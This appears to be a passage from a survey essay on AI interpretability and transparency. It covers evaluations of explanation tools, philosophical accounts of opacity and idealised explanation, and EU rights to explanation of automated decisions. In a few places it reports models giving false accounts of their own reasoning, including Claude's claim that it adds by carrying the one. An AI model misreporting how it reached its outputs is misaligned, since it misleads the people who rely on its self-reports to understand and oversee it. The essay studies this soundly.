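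When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any tool. When they gave no explanation or a false one, the best tools, which used gradients to measure how sensitive the decision is to each fact, raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues think this is because most of the other tools mainly reflect the facts in the prompt and their values, rather than which facts the decision depends on. For example, the model represents the user's trust score whether or not the score affects the decision.

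These results are discouraging because the conditions were so favourable. The rules were short, and the investigators knew all ten facts that could matter. But the models were small, each investigator had only ten cases, and natural language autoencoders weren't tested. The tests also measured whether a tool helps to predict a decision, whereas Nanda's team found autoencoders useful for noticing things nobody had thought to ask about.

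### Would a symbolic program of equal ability be any clearer?

*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (1a3orn, 2023) argues that there is probably no better alternative to building large language models out of weights. People who worry about AI sometimes call these models "giant inscrutable matrices", after the large tables of weights they consist of, and wish that researchers had chosen something more readable.

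The post first notes that every generally intelligent animal has a brain made of huge numbers of simple units, and that large networks, within a few years of arriving, overtook decades of work on specialised systems for vision, speech and translation. If intelligence needs many simple units, matrices are about the most convenient form for them, because anyone can copy the matrices, stop the computation and read every number, which isn't possible with a brain.

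1a3orn argues that large language models are hard to understand because of their subject matter. A model that predicts human writing has to represent nearly everything people write about. Any other kind of system that predicted writing equally well would have to represent as much, so it would be about as hard to understand.

The digit-recognition test described earlier supports this to some extent, since nobody has a short rule for what makes a 9. But the subject matter can't be the only cause, because networks that do the same task can differ a lot in how readable they are. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks on the same counting task and could translate only one into code. Weight-sparse transformers also have smaller circuits than ordinary transformers of equal ability.

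A commenter objects to the post's argument on the grounds that interpretability researchers assume a network can be translated into a more abstract, readable form. If so, the readable form exists, and it makes sense to wish that people had built it directly. This is right, but a readable form could exist that no one could find without first training a network. VIPER's trees, for example, were produced by training a network first.

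Another comment describes a hypothetical version of ChatGPT that programmers wrote by hand. It would have a chess engine for chess, an algebra package for algebra, and a long list of facts, including that penguins live in Antarctica. If someone changed "Antarctica" to "Canada" in that entry, penguins would start to appear in its poems about Canada.

1a3orn seems to be right that nobody could read the whole of such a program, but people rarely need to. They need to find the part relevant to their question, and the imaginary program would let them do that. In the models that Shone and Dunlap studied, making a model get one fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. Most of those neurons represented something related to the fact, so a patient reader could make sense of them, but there was nothing like a single line about penguins to change.

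## What transparency is held to require

The imaginary hand-written ChatGPT is transparent in one sense but not in another. Nobody could take in the whole program, but anyone could find the line about penguins and understand it. Lipton separates these two senses and adds a third:

- A model is simulatable, as described earlier, if a person can work out its output by hand.
- It is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has a meaning that people can grasp on its own.
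- It is algorithmically transparent if people understand how the training procedure behaves, for instance whether it always arrives at the same solution.

The three-rule list for re-arrest is transparent in all three ways, and CORELS certifies that its search has found the best list. The readmission model, with its 4,000 terms, is decomposable but hardly simulatable. The factory-scheduling rule is simulatable, because anyone can calculate it, but hardly decomposable, because its weights are hard to put into words.

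For a decision tree, simulatability can mean that a person can trace a single decision by hand or that they can predict what the tree will do in general. VIPER's tree for the running robot has 9,757 nodes, but if it were evenly balanced, reaching any given decision would take only about 13 questions. Someone could check one decision by hand and still have little idea what the robot would do next. This supports Lipton's point that a large tree can be less transparent than a compact network.

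### Opaque to whom?

The philosopher Paul Humphreys defined opacity, the opposite of transparency. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) quotes a 2004 passage in which he called many computer simulations epistemically opaque because people cannot inspect and verify most of their steps. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) starts from his later, broader definition, under which a system is opaque to a person at a particular time if that person doesn't know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. Zednik takes these to be the steps or states that the person could cite to explain an output.

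By this definition, a system is always opaque to someone in particular. COMPAS was opaque to Glenn Rodríguez, the prisoner who found an error on his form, but not to the company that designed it. A system can also become less opaque over time. Astra's Breakout network would mean nothing to a person looking at its 20,486 weights, but it became much clearer once a language model had translated it into Python. Humphreys calls a system essentially opaque to a person who cannot know the relevant elements with the time, money and computing power available, so better tools can make some of these systems transparent too.

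The definition leaves open what counts as relevant. A doctor can know every rule MYCIN applied without knowing why young children shouldn't be given tetracycline. Whether MYCIN is opaque to that doctor depends on whether the missing medical reason counts as an element of the system.

Kathleen Creel is more specific. *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2022) distinguishes three things a person may know about a program:

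- which algorithm the program as a whole carries out (functional transparency)
- how the code realises that algorithm (structural transparency)
- how the program ran on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data (run transparency).

Someone who has read the code that runs the past-tense network described earlier still lacks functional transparency if they don't know what method the network learned. The mistake on Rodríguez's form belongs under run transparency, because someone who knew both the formula and the code would still have missed it. Creel recommends seeking whichever kind of transparency is most useful for the task.

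### Different people, different questions

Zednik argues that the explanation a person needs depends on their role. He borrows a list of roles from Tomsett and colleagues and a set of questions from the vision scientist David Marr. A "what" question concerns which outputs the system gives for which inputs. A "why" question concerns the pattern in the world that makes those outputs appropriate. "How" and "where" questions concern the steps of the calculation and the parts that carry them out. For a bank that uses a program to assess loan applications, the main needs are:

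| Role | Example | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Teller who enters the data | What goes in and what comes out? |
| Executor | Employee who approves loans | Why does this score indicate a risk? |
| Examiner | Regulator | Why do some applicants score badly? Is it their place of birth? |
| Decision-subject | Applicant | Why did I get this result? |
| Data-subject | Earlier customer whose records trained the program | Which facts about me does it use? |
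| Creator | Engineer | How does it calculate the score? |

People therefore often have to look outside a system to explain it. The asthma pattern in the pneumonia model, for example, came from intensive care, which the model did not include.

Zednik may allow decision-subjects too few questions. He thinks they should be able to ask why but not what or how, since their data belong to them while the data structures and processes belong to the company. But Rodríguez already knew which answer was wrong and needed to know whether a different one would have changed the score, which is a "what" question.

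### Can a false explanation still help?

Rudin objects that an explanation of a black box must be wrong for some inputs. The philosopher Will Fleisher accepts that such explanations are imperfect, but replies that many good scientific models are too. For example, the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas, treats molecules as if they took up no space and did not attract one another. Both assumptions are false, yet a student who learns the law understands gases better.

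Fleisher describes three ways in which such deliberate falsehoods, or idealisations, help, and finds all three in LIME:

- They make a model simple enough to follow. LIME replaces a network with a weighted sum.
- They signal what makes no difference. The gas law sets the attraction between molecules to zero, and LIME greys out the parts of a picture that hardly affected the result.
- They isolate one pattern among many. A well-known model of why vampire bats share food assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, so that the long-term benefit of sharing stands out. LIME considers only small changes to a case, which are often the ones a loan applicant could make.

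His best example is a classifier that seemed good at telling wolves from huskies until LIME showed that it was relying on the snow in the background. The explanation was only approximate, but accurate enough to expose the fault.

The comparison with the gas law works only if users know what the explanation distorts. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 0°C in 22.4 litres, the gas law gives a pressure of 1.00 atmospheres, and the more accurate van der Waals equation gives about 0.5% less. In one litre at the same temperature, the gas law gives 22.4 atmospheres and the van der Waals equation gives 19.8. Chemists know that the law becomes unreliable in dense gases, and why, so they know when to stop using it.

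Someone reading a LIME explanation usually has no such guide. Suppose the black box computes exclusive-or, and LIME fits a weighted sum to all four cases, counting them equally. The output averages 0.5 whether x is 0 or 1, and the same is true of y, so the best fit gives both inputs a weight of zero. But changing either input always changes the output. These weights are wrong, yet they look the same as the zero for an input that really is irrelevant. Here the user would see from the terrible fit that something was wrong. In a model with forty inputs, the user could miss one such pair because the overall fit was good.

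Fleisher concedes that LIME and SHAP often disagree about the same decision, that people can manipulate some of these methods, and that successful uses may be rare so far. He claims only that nothing rules out success in principle. This is a good answer to Rudin's claim that such explanations cannot be trustworthy, but it gives a judge no reason to trust any particular explanation.

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, also answers Rudin by pointing to idealisation in science, and asks how to tell idealisation from deception. The gas law and a Dutch model of nitrogen both contain falsehoods, but the nitrogen model's idealisations seem to need revision, so falsehood can't be the test. Users therefore have to judge each distortion by how it affects the conclusions they want to draw.

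*Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* notes a further difference from ordinary science: a surrogate represents another model rather than something in the world. This partly supports Fleisher's view, since researchers can run a black box on as many inputs as they like to find where the surrogate fails. But it also supports Rudin's, because a hospital can replace a black box with a readable model, which a physicist can't do with a gas and the gas law.

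### Is it enough that the system works?

Some philosophers think reliability can matter more than explanation. Alex John London argues this for medicine, where doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. Maya Krishnan argues that "interpretability" is too unclear to be a useful goal, and that people who ask for it often want something else, such as accurate or fair decisions, which they may get in other ways. Durán and Jongsma, whom Doboszewski and Elder quote, hold that researchers may believe an AI system's results if the process that produced them is trustworthy most of the time.

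The pneumonia network is a hard case for this view because it was the most accurate model but might have sent people with asthma home. A defender of reliability can answer that nobody had tested the network in the conditions where it would be used. Doctors came to trust aspirin by giving it to patients, and researchers could have run a trial in which the network decided who was admitted. But such a trial might have revealed the problem through the deaths of asthma patients, whereas a doctor could find it by reading one rule.

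The reliability view is most convincing where people can check results safely by other means. Doboszewski and Elder examine such a case in astronomy. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world to make images of black holes. The telescopes are so few and far apart that many images fit the same data, so researchers have to add assumptions, for example about how smooth the image is. Astronomers are interested in machine learning because the analysis is slow and the amount of data is set to grow. The 2019 image used data from 2017, and a 2025 image used data from 2021. Planned extensions would increase observing time from about a week a year to about three months, and later to the whole year.

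Doboszewski and Elder would allow opaque learning methods only where other methods provide independent checks on the results. They see little need to make the opaque methods explainable then, and compare this to the way scientists can trust an instrument without understanding how it works.

They are more worried about the simulations of hot plasma in strong gravity that astronomers rely on to interpret observations of Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. Astronomers don't fully understand why these simulations succeed in some respects and fail in others. A learning method that depends on the simulations can inherit their faults, and explaining the method would not remove them.

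A similar disagreement concerns AI-based science in general. Koskinen argues that post-hoc explanations don't give researchers what they need to judge whether a result is valid. Peters (2024) replies in *Living with Uncertainty* that common methods do offer ways to check a classifier's decisions, and that trust in such science does not require full transparency.

Even a reliable model with a faithful explanation may say little about how the world works, according to Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. They describe two links:

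phenomenon ← model ← explanation

Reliability, meaning that the model's predictions match what happens, concerns the first link, and faithfulness concerns the second. Even if both were perfect, they would not establish that the model reaches its predictions in the way the phenomenon produces its outcomes.

A staircase lamp with two switches illustrates this. The lamp is on when exactly one switch is up, so the tidy exclusive-or network predicts it perfectly. One unit in the network detects whether at least one switch is up, and another detects whether both are. That explanation is completely faithful to the network, but nothing in the lamp's wiring detects either condition. Two wires run between the switches, each switch connects to one of them, and the lamp lights when both switches connect to the same wire.

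Oh and Jin conclude that explanations of this kind can suggest how a phenomenon might work, provided they have outside support such as established theory or an experiment. Their argument covers mechanistic explanations too, because a more detailed account of a network still describes the network, not the phenomenon. It also applies to readable models, although Oh and Jin don't discuss them. The additive model predicted deaths well and its curves were exact, but the lower risk it assigned to asthma patients did not mean that asthma protects people from pneumonia.

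### A double standard for machines?

Lipton points out that people have none of his three forms of transparency. John Zerilli and colleagues argue that critics therefore apply a double standard when they demand more of algorithms than of human decision-makers. A judge can give reasons for refusing bail, but nobody inspects the judge's neurons to see whether those reasons produced the decision. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) adds that human experts also rationalise their decisions afterwards and still perform reliably. The physicians who worked with Clancey, for example, often couldn't justify rules they believed and followed.

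Zednik replies that this argument does not account for the variety of people who deal with a system. Unlike someone correcting a judge's mistakes, an engineer who has to fix a program needs to know which internal quantities produce its errors.

There are also practical reasons to ask more of machines. Courts and hospitals have ways to handle opaque human reasoning, such as appeals, second opinions and professional liability. An error in a shared formula automatically recurs in every courtroom that uses it, unlike a mistake by one judge. Machines can also meet a higher standard more easily, since researchers can examine a network far more closely than a brain.

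Anyone who rejects a system merely because it can't give a complete account of itself is applying a double standard. But this doesn't show that the human standard is high enough. If judges' stated reasons are often rationalisations, that is a reason to check judges more carefully as well as to accept opaque programs. Claude's false claim that it adds by carrying the one suggests that machines can acquire this weakness too.

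### What a mechanistic explanation has to do

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability generally want more than a plausible reason. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set four conditions. The explanation must:

- concern the network itself, rather than the software around it
- refer to things that really exist inside the network
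- trace a chain of causes, step by step, from input to output
- make predictions that could turn out to be false.

The circuit for closing brackets meets these conditions reasonably well, and predictions based on it about the model's mistakes proved correct. Claude's explanation that it carries the one fails the second condition, because researchers found no such step in the mechanism they traced.

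Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the network give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation's intermediate steps also match the network's activations. The written rule for exclusive-or is only behaviourally faithful to the trained network.

They argue that each network has one ideal explanation, which a good account should approach. Méloux and colleagues' results make this hard to use in practice, because thousands of labelled circuits matched the activations of one tiny network. Researchers need some way to choose, and in *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect criteria from the philosophy of science. They consider three especially important for deciding between rival explanations: simplicity, success on new data, and being hard to vary. For the last they use

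hv(E) = log P(data | E) − k(E)

where P(data | E) is the probability of the observations if explanation E is true, and k(E) measures how complicated E is. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would increase this value. Suppose that logarithms are to base 2 and complexity is in bits. An added exception that makes the data eight times more probable gains 3 bits. If it takes 10 bits to state, the value falls by 7, and the exception isn't worth adding.

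Another criterion, co-explanation, rewards an explanation for connecting observations:

log [ P(x1 and x2 | E) / (P(x1 | E) × P(x2 | E)) ]

If E gives two kinds of mistake a probability of 0.5 each but implies that they always occur together, the result is log₂(0.5 / 0.25), or 1 bit. The bracket circuit does well on this measure because a single explanation, "it compares the average with a threshold", covers the mistakes with both stray brackets and long lists. "The model keeps track of open brackets" would need a separate exception for each.

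These criteria sometimes rank explanations differently. Simplicity alone can be measured in three ways: how many things an explanation mentions, how long it takes to state, and how short a program could generate it. Length also depends on what the reader already knows. A mathematician may find "the network multiplies matrices" the shorter account of the permutation network, while someone who has never used matrices may find it easier to describe 25 checks of where items go. The formulas make such disagreements more precise but don't settle them.

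Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the whole project depends on a conjecture they call explanatory optimism, which holds that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise. The networks that Huang and colleagues translated into short programs support this conjecture. Their method could not translate the network for brackets nested up to three deep, which gives some reason to doubt the conjecture but does not refute it, since another method might succeed.

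### What the law requires

In the European Union, a person sometimes has a legal right to an explanation of an automated decision. The leading case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone company refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy.

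CK asked how the assessment worked. The company said little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed the rest was a trade secret. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. CK went back to court. The company's account also appeared to be untrue, since it gave her a very good credit rating, which does not fit with the refusal.

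The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions made solely by automated means. The Austrian court asked what this covers. Its appointed expert thought CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. To let her check these, the company would also have to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after her own.

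The Court of Justice, by contrast, held that CK has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. The explanation is meant to let her give her view of the decision and contest it, which she cannot do with a formula she doesn't understand. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse the company from explaining it. The Court added that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

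The ruling therefore requires an explanation to be both understandable and faithful, qualities that tend to be hard to combine. "Equal weighting" is easy to follow but apparently did not describe the real assessment, and a bare formula could be perfectly faithful and still be no use to her. By this standard, publishing the COMPAS formula alone would not have been enough for Rodríguez, but telling him what his score would have been with the corrected answer might have been.

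Anyone with access to a model can rerun it to see what one change would do. Barceló and colleagues showed that finding the smallest change that would reverse a decision is harder, especially for networks. A lender who expects to be asked for that smallest change therefore has a legal reason to prefer a simpler model.

The Court ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. Austria's law was incompatible with this because it generally denied access where it would reveal a business secret.

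A second right extends to decisions in which a human takes part. Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask whoever used the system to explain its role and the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's European federation, notes that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

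It is unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but nine days before that, the EU published an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the amendment postponed sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the listed systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the firm's summary mentions no change to it, which suggests that it kept its original date. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a company could argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until then. For now, someone in CK's position can rely more safely on the GDPR.

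### Where the accounts conflict

Some of these accounts seem to disagree only because they use the same words for different things. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that "opacity" can refer to a property of an AI system or to the situation of the people trying to understand it. Lipton mostly describes systems, and Humphreys describes people. A hospital that used the pneumonia model would face at least four separate questions:

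| Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| Can we rely on this risk figure? | Tests under the conditions in which the hospital will use the model |
| What does the model do with a history of asthma? | A faithful explanation of the model |
| Does asthma protect people from pneumonia? | Medical knowledge or further studies |
| Why did you send me home, and can I object? | An accurate reason that the patient can understand |

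Answering one question does not necessarily answer the others. London's point about aspirin concerns the first question, and Oh and Jin warn against treating an answer to the second as an answer to the third.

Other disagreements are substantive, such as the one over whether enough testing can replace inspection. Defenders of reliability think it can, whereas Creel considers it unsatisfactory to treat opaque systems purely as instruments. Whether testing is enough depends largely on whether a mistake would be noticed before it did serious harm. A hospital may learn of a mistake only when a patient dies, whereas astronomers have time to compare several images of a black hole.

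Zednik disagrees with Ayonrinde and Jaburi about how many good explanations a system can have. Zednik regards many as equally legitimate, including explanations in terms of hardware, calculations or goals. Ayonrinde and Jaburi can accept this for different levels of description, but they still expect one best account of the algorithm. If several incompatible accounts of the algorithm kept passing every test, as they did for the small exclusive-or networks, it would be hard to maintain that only one was right.

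Fleisher and Rudin disagree about whether an approximate explanation is good enough. That seems to depend on what the explanation is for. Engineers looking for faults can use an explanation that is often wrong, because they can test each suspicion, as with the snow behind the wolves. A person refused a loan usually can't test anything, and Fleisher himself says that an explanation owed to such a person has to be true. If the lender blames a low income when the decision depended on something else, the lender has not respected the person's right to an explanation, even if the same approximation is useful to its engineers.
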